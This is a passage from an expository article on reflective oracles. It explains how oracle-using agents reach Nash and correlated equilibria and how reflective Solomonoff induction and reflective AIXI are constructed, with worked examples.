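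To make a copy match its main player, the game adds an auxiliary player for each copy. The copy and the auxiliary player play a variant of Matching Pennies:

- The copy gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise.
- The auxiliary player gets 1 if it matches the main player and the copy does not, and 0 otherwise.

Let the main player choose 1 with probability x and the copy with probability y. The auxiliary player expects y(1 − x) from choosing 0 and x(1 − y) from choosing 1, a difference of y − x. If y were greater than x at a Nash equilibrium, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy would then always choose 0 to match, so y would be 0, contradicting y > x. If y were less than x, both would always choose 1, so y would be 1, contradicting y < x. Therefore y = x at any Nash equilibrium.

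The game has n main players, nB copies and nB auxiliary players, for a total of n(2B + 1). Nash's theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium. At equilibrium, each main player chooses 1 if P(Mᵢ = 1) is above pᵢ, chooses 0 if it is below, and can mix the two only if P(Mᵢ = 1) equals pᵢ. The resulting oracle is therefore reflective on the set.

The liar makes one query, about itself, so n and B are both 1 and the game has three players. The main player gets 0.5 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 minus the copy's action, which averages 1 − x because the copy also chooses 1 with probability x. The main player would do better by choosing 1 if x were below 0.5 and by choosing 0 if x were above it, so x = 0.5. The auxiliary player must also choose each action with probability 0.5, since otherwise the copy would strictly prefer one action.

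Nash's theorem itself rests on a fixed-point theorem, but only in finitely many dimensions. The game is useful because any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria also finds an oracle for the set. The probabilities may be irrational, such as 1 − 1/√2 for the machine that makes two queries, but a program can still represent them exactly as solutions of polynomial equations.

The Kakutani–Fan proof covers all machines and thresholds at once, but it doesn't provide a procedure for finding an oracle. The game does, and the procedure is finite, but it covers much less. For example, it leaves out the machine that samples from a completion, because that machine can make any number of queries and use any number of different thresholds.

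### A list that contains its own diagonal

Reflective oracles also bear on a general question about diagonal arguments. William Lawvere's 1969 fixed-point theorem starts with a list of functions from a set A to a set X, indexed by the members of A. Let f(a) be the function with index a, and suppose the list contains every function of the relevant kind. Given any function h from X to itself, define g(a) = h(f(a)(a)). The function g must be on the list at some index i, so g(i) = f(i)(i). By definition, g(i) is also h(f(i)(i)), so g(i) = h(g(i)), which makes g(i) a fixed point of h.

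Diagonal arguments use the contrapositive of this theorem. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no list indexed by A can contain every function from A to {0, 1}. But if X is the interval from 0 to 1 and all functions must be continuous, h always has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, so the argument no longer rules out a complete list.

MIRI raised, as a problem in decision theory, whether a complete list exists in this continuous setting. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, proves that none does if the set of continuous functions has the standard kind of topology. McCallum also derives Brouwer's theorem from a generalized version of Lawvere's, in which A has two different topologies. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) cautions that this derivation requires an extra condition, which the existence of a complete list doesn't guarantee.

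With machines in place of continuous functions, a reflective oracle does provide a complete list. Let f(i)(n) be the crossover probability of machine i on input n. If some machine always halts with output 0 or 1, and outputs 1 with probability g(n) on input n, then g is on the list. Diagonalization does not produce a function outside the list. A machine can take n, sample from the completion of machine n on input n, and output the opposite, so that it outputs 1 with probability 1 − f(n)(n). This machine always halts, so its probability function is on the list at some index i. Then f(i)(i) = 1 − f(i)(i), which gives f(i)(i) = 0.5, as for the liar.

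*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) uses a similar list to construct a mathematical universe in which the real numbers are countable. Cantor's proof that they are uncountable fails there because the universe lacks the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice. The construction uses a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that Joseph Miller discovered. If program n computes the same number between 0 and 1 from every encoding of the sequence, then that number is the sequence's nth entry.

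The proof that such a sequence exists closely resembles the proof for reflective oracles. For any candidate sequence, the proof assigns each program the smallest closed interval that contains every number it might compute from the different encodings. The interval is a single point if the program always computes the same number, and may be wider if the program gives different results or no result. A generalization of Kakutani's theorem then shows that there is a sequence in which every entry lies in its program's interval.

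## Why do agents that use the oracle play a Nash equilibrium?

A reflective oracle answers queries about machines in general, and its definition does not involve agents, payoffs or games. Fallenstein and colleagues connect it to game theory by designing an agent that finds its best action with a single query, and putting several of these agents into the same world.

### An agent that makes one query

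A machine W, the world program, simulates the agent's world and outputs a description of what happened. If the agent is uncertain about the laws of physics or the initial state of the world, W first picks a hypothesis at random, with the probabilities the agent assigns, and then runs it. W contains the agent's own program, A. In Fallenstein and colleagues' example, the outcome is $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1.

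The agent follows causal decision theory, so it chooses the action with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. It therefore needs another machine, W(a), that outputs what would happen if the agent took action a. If the agent is a robot, W(a) might run the same simulation as W but replace the signal from the robot's decision-making component with a. In the example, W(0) outputs $20 and W(1) outputs $15.

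A utility function u gives each outcome a rational value from 0 to 1. This range is a convention, since rescaling all the utilities does not change which action is best. Let u be 1 for $20 and 0.75 for $15.

Comparing the actions by running W(0) and W(1) many times could lead to an endless regress if the world contains other agents like this one. Instead, the agent uses a machine E that runs W(0) and W(1) once each, outputs 1 with probability

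(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

and otherwise outputs 0. The difference between two utilities is at least −1 and at most 1, so this is always a valid probability. The agent does not run E. It puts the query (E, 0.5) to the oracle and takes the answer as its action:

A = O(E, 0.5)

In the example, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is less than 0.5, so a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent gets $20.

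The method also works when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose action 0 always has utility 0.5, while action 1 has utility 1 with probability 0.6 and utility 0 otherwise. E outputs 1 with probability 0.75 if action 1 turns out well in its simulation, and with probability 0.25 if it turns out badly. Overall, E outputs 1 with probability 0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.55. This is above 0.5, so the oracle answers 1, which is correct because action 1 has expected utility 0.6, compared with 0.5 for action 0.

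Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 0.5) if and only if the agent's action maximizes expected utility. Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 0.5 exactly when U(1) is greater than U(0), and below 0.5 exactly when U(1) is smaller. A reflective oracle must answer 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and a utility-maximizing agent must choose its action the same way. The agent's action is the oracle's answer, so these are the same requirement. If the two expected utilities are equal, both the oracle and the agent may randomize. The proof assumes that W(0) and W(1) halt with probability 1, so that E does too.

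The agent never learns the expected utilities themselves, only which is larger. One query is enough for this, however small the difference.

The theorem takes the machine W(a) for granted. Fallenstein and colleagues require it to agree with W when a is the action the agent takes, but this doesn't rule out every bad model. Suppose a faulty W(a) outputs $0 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. The agent takes action 1, gets the predicted $15, and never finds out that action 0 would have given it $20. The agent makes the best choice according to W(a), and its designer has to make sure that W(a) is right.

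### Choosing among more than two actions

With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on. Each comparison takes one query about a machine like E. If actions 0, 1 and 2 have utilities 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the first machine outputs 1 with probability 0.65, so action 1 beats action 0. The second outputs 1 with probability 0.45, so action 1 also beats action 2.

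If all three actions are equally good, the oracle's random answers can produce any mixture of them. For example, the oracle might answer that action 1 is better than action 0 half the time, and that action 2 is better than the winner of that comparison a third of the time. The agent then plays each action with probability 1/3, as in the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

With a reflective oracle, the agent still chooses a best action, but it can now also do so with an oracle that isn't reflective. If action 2 is better than both of the others, the agent will choose it even if the oracle is wrong about which of those two is better.

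### Several agents in one world

Suppose the world contains n agents, each with two actions. A machine F takes all their actions and outputs the outcome. The machine Wᵢ(a) runs F with action a for agent i and, for every other agent, the output of that agent's own program. Each agent i has its own utility function uᵢ and comparison machine Eᵢ, and its action is O(Eᵢ, 0.5).

With two players, E₁ runs player 2's program, which makes a query about E₂, and E₂ runs player 1's program, which makes a query about E₁. Quining gives each program the code it needs. Every player makes one query and halts, so any other machine can safely run it.

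Player i's payoff for a combination of actions is the expected value of uᵢ when F runs with those actions. Let sᵢ be the probability that player i chooses 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries (E₁, 0.5) to (Eₙ, 0.5).

The proof applies the single-agent theorem to each player. In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that maximize its expected payoff against the others' strategies. Wᵢ(a) runs the other players' actual programs, so it represents exactly those strategies. Since separate oracle calls are independent, the players randomize independently, as Nash's definition requires. Player i's choice is therefore a best response exactly when the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 0.5), and the players are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle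 is reflective on all n such queries.

We can represent any game with rational payoffs by letting F output the list of actions. Every reflective oracle then produces an equilibrium of the game. Reflective oracles exist by the Kakutani–Fan theorem, so this gives another proof that such games have equilibria.

To construct an oracle from a given equilibrium, we have it answer 1 to the query (Eᵢ, 0.5) with probability sᵢ for each player i. Each of these answers is correct given the others because the strategies are in equilibrium, so by the theorem about fixing some answers in advance, we can extend them to a complete oracle.

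Taylor's *Forum Digest* calls this a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria, but many oracles lead to the same equilibrium of a given game. These oracles give the same answers about the players but may differ about unrelated machines, such as the machine M for which O(M, 0.5) has three possible solutions.

### Matching Pennies again

In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0. The first player, who wants a match, wins with probability s₂ by playing heads and 1 − s₂ by playing tails, so

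P(E₁ = 1) = (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1) / 2 = s₂.

The same calculation for the second player gives P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − s₁.

If s₁ were above 0.5, E₂ would output 1 with probability below 0.5, so the oracle would always answer 0 and s₂ would be 0. But then E₁ would never output 1, and s₁ would be 0 too. If s₁ were below 0.5, s₂ would be 1, which would make s₁ 1 as well. So s₁ must be 0.5. Any value of s₂ other than 0.5 would force s₁ to be 0 or 1, so s₂ is also 0.5.

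Each player's program queries the oracle about which action is better. Neither program contains an instruction to randomize, but the players act randomly because the oracle's only consistent answers are random.

Changing one player's payoffs can change how often the other player plays heads without changing how often the first does. Suppose the first player's utility for matching on tails drops to 0.5. Then P(E₁ = 1) = 0.75 · s₂ + 0.25, which equals 0.5 when s₂ is 1/3. The second player now plays heads only a third of the time, although its own payoffs are the same as before, and the first player still plays heads half the time.

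### Ordinary players and a shared oracle

Each agent needs only a model of its world. It has no separate procedure for dealing with opponents and doesn't give them the special status that players have in game theory. It chooses the action with the best effects, and when all the agents do this, they play a Nash equilibrium. The players must agree about the world, because the theorem uses the same F for all of them.

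The result doesn't explain why players reach one equilibrium rather than another. Consider a coordination game in which both players get 1 if both choose 1, both get 0.5 if both choose 0, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each player's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 0.75 · s + 0.25, where s is the probability that the other player chooses 1. There are three consistent solutions:

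| Probability that each player chooses 1 | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both players prefer the first equilibrium, but the other two also come from reflective oracles. The players' programs are the same in all three cases, so the choice of oracle alone determines which equilibrium they play. The model doesn't explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium, because it builds that shared expectation into the oracle.

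The players must also use the same oracle. Suppose one player's oracle corresponds to the first equilibrium and the other's to the second. Both oracles are reflective, but one player chooses 1, the other chooses 0, and they get nothing. Each oracle is correct about an opponent who uses that same oracle, but here the opponent uses a different one. Assuming that every agent uses the same oracle is a strong assumption about any real world.

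In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, so these agents defect with every reflective oracle, even against identical copies of themselves.

Stricter requirements on the oracle can exclude some equilibria. *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015), an account of a workshop Taylor took part in, adapts the idea of a trembling-hand equilibrium, which remains reasonable when players occasionally make mistakes. The adapted version adds a little noise to the programs' oracle calls, finds a reflective oracle for the noisy programs, and takes the limit as the noise shrinks to zero.

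For example, suppose two players each get 1 if both choose 1, and otherwise get nothing. Both choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. P(E₁ = 1) is (1 + s₂)/2, which is exactly 0.5 when s₂ is 0, so the oracle can answer 0. With any noise, s₂ is slightly above 0 and P(E₁ = 1) is above 0.5, so the oracle must answer 1. The limit therefore excludes the equilibrium in which both choose 0. In the coordination game above, however, choosing 0 is strictly better against an opponent who almost always chooses 0, so the inferior equilibrium remains in the limit.

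### Decisions that remain good once made

Fallenstein and colleagues compare their result to a justification of mixed equilibria by the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, which deals with actions that are evidence about things they can't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a standard example. A man can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo and wants to avoid Death, who is good at predicting where he will be. If he decides on Damascus, this is evidence that Death will be there, so he would be better off in Aleppo. If he decides on Aleppo, he would be better off in Damascus.

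An action is ratifiable, or self-ratifying, if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent takes into account that it is taking that action. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) uses U(B|A) for the expected utility of act B given the news that the agent does A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A) for every alternative B. Neither city is ratifiable. But if the man can flip a coin and Death can't predict how it will land, the two cities are equally dangerous, and flipping the coin is ratifiable.

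Skyrms discusses a harder case, the Mean Demon, in which the agent can't use a coin. The agent loses 50 if the demon correctly predicts the first act, 100 if it correctly predicts the second, and nothing if it is wrong. Neither act is ratifiable. Skyrms shows that an agent can't consistently be sure both that it will maximize expected utility and how it will break any tie. If it doesn't know how it will break ties, there is exactly one consistent set of beliefs, which gives the first act probability 2/3 and the second 1/3. Both acts then have the same expected utility.

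An agent with a reflective oracle is in much the same position, since the oracle breaks its ties. Let action 1 be the act with the larger possible loss, let s be its probability, and let the demon predict the agent by also querying the oracle with (E, 0.5). We rescale the losses of 100, 50 and 0 to utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Action 1 then has expected utility 1 − s and action 0 has 0.5 + 0.5 · s, so P(E = 1) = 0.75 · (1 − s). The only consistent value is s = 1/3, which matches Skyrms's result. The demon can learn this probability but not which action the agent will take.

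Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that a ratifiable act always exists if randomizing doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff and a randomized act provides no evidence beyond that of the acts it mixes. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, as Nash's does. To show why the second condition matters, Halpern describes a predictor who puts $1,000 in a red or a blue box, whichever it expects the agent not to choose. A fair coin flip is ratifiable. But if the predictor uses the red box whenever it foresees any randomizing, then randomizing is evidence that the money is in the red box, so choosing red outright would be better. Choosing either box outright is evidence that the money is in the other, so no act is ratifiable.

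No machine with a reflective oracle could be this second predictor. If it always halted with the right prediction, we could put it in a world program, and the oracle would have no consistent answer to the agent's query about which box to choose. This would contradict the theorem that a reflective oracle exists. The predictor would have to determine whether the agent's probability of choosing red is exactly 0 or 1, and a machine can only estimate that probability.

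Even when a mixed strategy is ratifiable, it is not clear why a player should use it. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, points out that if a player mixes two actions in equilibrium, both must be equally good, so the player has no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to any other mixture, or to either action alone. In the modified Matching Pennies game, for instance, the second player plays heads exactly a third of the time because of the first player's payoffs, and gains nothing by doing so.

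Agents with a reflective oracle don't choose their probabilities, so they need no reason for them. They follow the oracle's answers, which have the right probabilities because the oracle is reflective. This avoids Gibbard's puzzle by assumption and gives the player no new motive. Gibbard suggests that the equilibrium could instead be one of beliefs. Each player might choose a definite action, as long as the other player is uncertain about it to the right degree. With a reflective oracle, by contrast, the actions are random, and the players predict one another using the true probabilities.

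Ratifiability also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents play. In the coordination game, both actions are self-ratifying, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists how an agent should choose in such cases as an unsolved problem.

### Correlated answers

Rational players don't always end up at a Nash equilibrium. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, argued that common knowledge of rationality leads to a correlated equilibrium, which is a more general kind. In Skyrms's account of the argument, the players start with the same probabilities, and each gets some private information and then maximizes expected utility. The resulting correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the players already know what they are going to do.

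A correlated equilibrium works as if a mediator picked a combination of actions at random and told each player only that player's part. The players are in equilibrium if each does best by following the instruction, given what the player can infer from it about the others. In the coordination game, the mediator could flip a fair coin to decide whether to tell both players to choose 1 or both to choose 0. A player told to choose 0 knows the other was told the same, and so chooses 0. Each player gets 0.75 on average. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices are not independent.

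A reflective oracle can't act as this mediator because its answers to separate calls are independent. *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a workshop that tried to fix this by choosing a whole table of answers at random, so that answers to different queries could be correlated. The reflection condition stayed almost the same. This led to what the report calls a "joint Nash equilibrium", in which each player takes into account how the other players' actions are correlated with one another but ignores how they are correlated with its own.

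This allows strange outcomes. In Matching Pennies, a table might make both players choose heads half the time and both choose tails the other half. Each player sees an opponent who plays heads with probability 0.5, so both actions seem equally good. But the choices always match, so the second player always loses and would switch if it took its own answer into account.

Taylor solves the problem in *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*. An oracle is again a table of answers drawn from a probability distribution, but each possible answer must now be correct given that the oracle gives it. In the Matching Pennies example, the answer "heads" to the second player is wrong, because whenever the second player gets it, the first player is also playing heads. When players ask which action is best, the distributions that meet Taylor's condition correspond exactly to the correlated equilibria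 of the game.

Taylor has to exclude queries that depend on the probabilities of their own answers, because otherwise the liar paradox would return. The liar outputs the opposite of whatever answer it gets, so either answer is wrong once the oracle gives it, and randomizing between them no longer helps. Players' queries don't cause this problem, because a player's best action depends only on what the others do. Taylor also considers only a finite set of machines that provably halt.

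An advantage of Taylor's oracles is that they form a convex set, unlike ordinary reflective oracles. In the coordination game, suppose we average an ordinary oracle that always answers 1 to both players with one that always answers 0. Each player would then choose 1 with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Each comparison machine would output 1 with probability 0.625, so a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 every time. The averaged oracle answers 1 only half the time, so it is not reflective. With Taylor's oracles, we can instead flip a coin to pick one of the two complete tables of answers, and the players stay coordinated.

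Convexity matters for an agent that wants to know how changing its own policy would affect the equilibrium. With ordinary reflective oracles, there is in general no continuous way to choose an oracle as the machines change, so a small change in policy may make the equilibrium jump. Taylor's follow-up, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, proves that the set of correlated solutions is always non-empty and convex and has a closed graph as the game's parameters vary. Kakutani's theorem requires these properties, so one can use it again to look for consistent policies.

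Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute. An algorithm can find an approximate one in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Taylor conjectures that the same is true of approximate correlated oracles for any finite set of queries.

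## How are Solomonoff induction and AIXI rebuilt to include their equals?

The agents in the previous section start out knowing how their world works, and each makes a single choice. Solomonoff induction and AIXI instead consider every program that might be generating their data, and they keep predicting or acting as more data comes in. Neither considers a world that contains its equal, because each needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses has.

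In the reflective versions, the hypotheses and the reasoner use the same reflective oracle. We must then show that the reasoner is itself a machine with that oracle, because otherwise its hypotheses could not include worlds that contain it.

### Every machine is a hypothesis

A hypothesis about a sequence of bits is a machine that takes the bits so far as input and outputs the next one. It may query the oracle about any machine, including the predictor. Its completion, ν, gives every string x a probability ν(x).

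The predictor doesn't have to screen its hypotheses, because with a reflective oracle every machine has a completion. A program can list all machines by writing out every possible program text, but no program can list only the machines that always produce a next bit. Completion doesn't change the machines that always produce a bit, so the completions of all machines on the full list are exactly the distributions over sequences that machines with this oracle can sample from.

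Describing a hypothesis by its next bit is slightly less general than the usual Solomonoff approach, in which programs write out a whole sequence. Leike and colleagues note that, without an oracle, next-bit machines cover every computable distribution but not every hypothesis in the usual Solomonoff class.

### Prediction by rejection sampling

Fallenstein and colleagues define the reflective predictor as a procedure that takes the string x seen so far and outputs a guess at the next bit:

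1. Pick a machine at random according to the prior weights, and let ν be its completion.
2. Keep the machine with probability ν(x). Otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Sample the next bit from ν and output it.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. A simple way to do step 2 is to sample each bit of x from ν, given the true bits before it, and keep the machine only if every sampled bit matches.

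Suppose there are only two hypotheses: a fair coin, with weight 3/4, and a source that always produces 1, with weight 1/4. The predictor has seen the string 11, which has probability 1/4 under the coin and probability 1 under the other source. In any one round, the procedure picks and keeps the coin with probability 3/4 · 1/4 = 3/16 and the other source with probability 1/4 · 1 = 4/16. The machine it finally keeps is therefore the coin with probability 3/7 and the other source with probability 4/7. The next bit is 1 with probability 3/7 · 1/2 + 4/7 = 11/14, which is what Bayes' rule gives.

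In general, a round picks and keeps ν with probability w(ν) · ν(x), so the procedure outputs 1 with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where ξ is the weighted mixture of all the completions. Each round succeeds with probability ξ(x), which is never zero because the hypotheses include a fair coin, which gives every string a positive probability. The procedure therefore halts with probability 1, although it may need very many rounds.

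This makes the predictor a machine that always outputs a bit, so it is on its own list of hypotheses. A source that consults the predictor is on the list too. Any other machine can also find the predictor's forecasts by binary search, without running the procedure.

Fallenstein's first attempt was more complicated, because the original oracle gave useful answers only about machines that halt with every possible oracle. The predictor therefore had to halt even if the oracle's answers were wrong. It drew one program and asked the oracle whether it was a valid hypothesis. If not, the predictor output zeros forever. If so, it output a 1 and then ran a safe version of the program. The forecasts came from the sequences that began with 1. Taylor's *Forum Digest* notes that the multibit oracle made the definition much simpler.

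### Why the predictor learns

As in ordinary Solomonoff induction, the mixture dominates every hypothesis ν, meaning that ξ(x) is always at least w(ν) · ν(x). This lets us bound the predictor's errors. Suppose ν is the true source. At each step, let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, and let q be the predictor's forecast.

Dominance implies that ln(ν(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w(ν)), however long x is. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, and by a standard inequality, each term is at least the expected value of 2(p − q)². So the expected total of (p − q)² over the infinite sequence is at most ½ · ln(1/w(ν)), or about 3.5 for a source with weight 1/1024. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero.

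Fallenstein and colleagues state that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities for every source that a machine with the oracle can generate. One such source defeats ordinary Solomonoff induction by always emitting the bit that the predictor considers less likely. With a reflective oracle, this source queries whether the predictor's forecast for 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

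The forecasts don't have to be right from the start. Suppose the hypotheses that describe this source correctly have a combined weight of c after the data so far, and all the others together give the next bit a probability 0.8 of being 1. If s is the true probability that the source outputs 1, the forecast is c · s + (1 − c) · 0.8. The oracle's answer has to be consistent with this forecast, which determines s:

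| Weight c of the correct hypotheses | Forecast for 1 | True probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In the first row, the source fools the predictor. The forecast is above 0.5 whatever s is, so the oracle always answers 1 and the source outputs 0. Each success is evidence for the correct hypotheses, so their weight grows. Once c is large enough, neither definite answer is consistent, and the oracle has to randomize so that the forecast is exactly 0.5. As c approaches 1, the true probability also approaches 0.5, so the forecast becomes accurate even though the source still outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer.

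### Weights that a program can only approximate from below

Step 1 of the procedure requires a machine that can pick hypotheses with exactly the right weights. This is a problem for a common prior in this field, which gives each machine the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the machine's code. No program can compute K in general, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the code. A program can only keep searching and raise its estimate of the weight whenever it finds a shorter program that prints the code.

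Estimates from below aren't enough to compute the weights 2^−K, because the weights add up to less than 1 and a program can't compute their total either. If the total were exactly 1, such estimates would be enough, because once they totaled 0.999, no weight could be more than 0.001 above its estimate.

A comment on *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that rejection sampling doesn't extend to such weights. Suppose the weights total 0.9, so that step 1 runs forever with probability 0.1 in every round. If the mixture gives x probability 0.001, the procedure outputs a bit with probability only 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the oracle can assign the other 99% arbitrarily. As x grows longer and its probability falls, the oracle's share grows, so the data influence the forecast less and less.

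It would be better to sample directly from the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x), where a is the next bit. A machine can do this if it can approximate the probability of each output from below. It first draws a random point between 0 and 1. Each time its estimate for an output rises, it covers a new part of the interval with a segment as long as the rise, and labels the segment with that output. When a segment covers the random point, the machine outputs the segment's label and halts. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, part of the interval is never covered, and the machine runs forever if the point is there.

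This works only if the estimates never have to fall, because the machine may already have halted. A program can approximate the numerator and denominator of ξ(xa)/ξ(x) from below, but its estimate of the ratio may fall when its estimate of the denominator rises.

### A machine that consults the oracle about itself

Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a machine Q, which divides by a different number. In place of ξ(x), Q uses the probability that its own completion, written Q̄, gives to x. The probability that Q outputs a after x is

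Q(a | x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(xa) / Q̄(x),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. Q can approximate the numerator from below by including more and more hypotheses and improving its estimates of their weights. It gets its own code from the recursion theorem, and then finds Q̄(x) to any precision by binary search. Since the denominator no longer has to be approximated from below, the ratio can be, and Q can sample from it.

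The definition isn't circular, because Q̄(x) depends only on Q's behavior on strings shorter than x. Q also queries the oracle about its own code instead of running it.

Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so dominance follows in one line:

Q̄(xa) = Q̄(x) · Q̄(a | x) ≥ Q̄(x) · Q(a | x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(xa) ≥ w(ν) · ν(xa).

The same line shows that Q's probabilities are valid. After x, they add up to Σ w(ν) · ν(x) / Q̄(x), which is at most 1 because the inequality holds for x. The inequality holds for the empty string because Q̄ is 1 there and the weights total at most 1. Q̄(x) is never zero, since Q̄ dominates the fair coin.

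Q̄ can differ from the mixture. Suppose the only hypotheses are a source that always produces 1, with weight 0.5, and a fair coin, with weight 0.25. At the first step, Q outputs 1 with probability 0.625 and 0 with probability 0.125, and otherwise runs forever. If the oracle splits the missing 0.25 evenly, the completed probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. After a first 1, Q outputs another 1 with probability 0.5625/0.75 = 0.75 and 0 with probability about 0.08, and otherwise runs forever. The completed probability of a second 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.75 to about 0.92, depending on the oracle. Dividing the mixture's probabilities would give 0.5625/0.625 = 0.9.

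The proof that the predictor learns uses only dominance, so it still holds for Q̄. Q̄'s early forecasts may be partly arbitrary, but its total error has the same bound.

Wyeth and colleagues construct Q for mixtures of strategies, where Q represents an opponent whose strategy is unknown. The same argument works for bits or percepts. Leike and colleagues had used the same idea in 2016, dividing by the completed mixture on the shorter history.

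### From predicting to acting

Reflective AIXI extends reflective Solomonoff induction by letting the hypotheses take actions as inputs. An environment is a machine that takes the history and the agent's latest action and outputs the next percept, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. If the oracle handles only single bits, the machine outputs the percept one bit at a time. The environment assigns probabilities to percepts but not to the agent's actions. A policy is a machine that takes the history and outputs an action. The typed oracle described earlier completes both kinds of machine.

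The agent may live forever, so its total reward could be infinite. To avoid this, we multiply the reward at step t by a discount weight γₜ and choose weights with a finite sum. Let Γₜ be the sum of the weights from step t onward. The value of a policy is the expected discounted reward from step t onward, divided by Γₜ to keep it between 0 and 1.

The optimal value V* is the highest value that any policy can achieve. For an environment ν, after a history h and an action a, it is

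V*(h, a) = Σ ν(e | h, a) · (γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V*(h, a, e)) / Γₜ.

The sum runs over the possible percepts e, r is the reward in e, and V*(h, a, e) is the value of the best action at the next step. If γₜ is 2^−t, for example, the next reward and everything after it each get half the weight.

### Estimating values with the oracle

This formula covers an infinite future, but a program can approximate it by ignoring everything from some step m onward. Because all rewards are between 0 and 1, this changes the value by at most Γₘ/Γₜ. With weights of 2^−t, looking ten steps ahead leaves an error of at most 1/1024.

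There are finitely many actions and percepts, so only finitely many histories are possible within ten steps. The agent can find the probability of each percept by binary search, then calculate the best choice at every point, working backward from the end. With a longer look-ahead and more precise probabilities, it can estimate V* as closely as it likes and know how large its error might be. The agent must also be able to estimate Γₜ, which Wyeth and colleagues assume it can.

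Ordinary AIXI can't do this, because its forecasts are only limit-computable and never come with a known margin of error.

### Why estimates cannot break a tie

An agent that has good estimates of the values of two actions may still not know which is better. Suppose that going left brings a reward of 1 now and nothing afterward, while going right brings nothing now and a reward of 1 at every later step. If the reward at step t has weight 2^−t, starting from t = 1, both actions have a value of exactly 0.5. Looking ten steps ahead, the agent finds that going right is worth between 0.499 and 0.5. Looking further narrows the range, but the agent can never rule out that going right is slightly worse.

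An agent that keeps refining its estimates until it sees a difference will never act when two actions are exactly equal in value. It could instead stop at a fixed precision and accept an action that may be slightly worse than the best. Leike and Hutter use this kind of compromise to get a limit-computable version of AIXI. But in games, such a small error can matter a great deal. In Matching Pennies, players randomize only when their two actions are exactly equal in value, so an equilibrium depends on how they behave at exact ties.

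The agent can avoid the problem with the same method as the agent in the previous section. Let T be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(V*(h, left) − V*(h, right) + 1) / 2

and otherwise outputs 0. The agent puts the query (T, 0.5) to the oracle, and goes left if the answer is 1 and right if it is 0. For the same reason as before, the answer always points to an optimal action, and the agent doesn't need to know whether the two values are equal.

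T can only estimate the two values, but it can still output 1 with exactly the right probability. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, and improves its estimate of the target probability until it can tell which is larger. It would run forever only if the random number equaled the target probability, and the chance of that is zero.

Every environment in the class provably has an optimal policy that a machine with the oracle can carry out. The policy is usually random, because the oracle may randomize at ties. Deterministic optimal policies always exist too, but Leike and colleagues note that machines with the oracle typically can't compute them. A fixed rule such as "go left if the values are equal" requires the agent to distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference.

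### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI is the optimal policy for a mixture of all the environments in the class. This mixture also belongs to the class, by rejection sampling or by the construction of Q. The result about optimal policies therefore applies to it, so a machine with a reflective oracle can implement reflective AIXI.

When two reflective AIXIs play Matching Pennies, the first agent's hypotheses therefore include a program that runs the game with the second agent built into the environment. This hypothesis has a positive prior weight that depends on the program's length. The second agent likewise has a hypothesis that contains the first. Ordinary AIXI has no hypothesis that contains another AIXI. The two reflective agents can have different priors, as long as they use the same oracle.

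A comment on *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* mentions a rough Haskell implementation of reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI that passes the language's type checks.

Whether these agents learn to play well against unknown opponents is a separate question, because an agent can have the right hypothesis without learning that it is true. Agents that already know the game and one another's programs are simpler to analyze.

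### Several informed agents in one game

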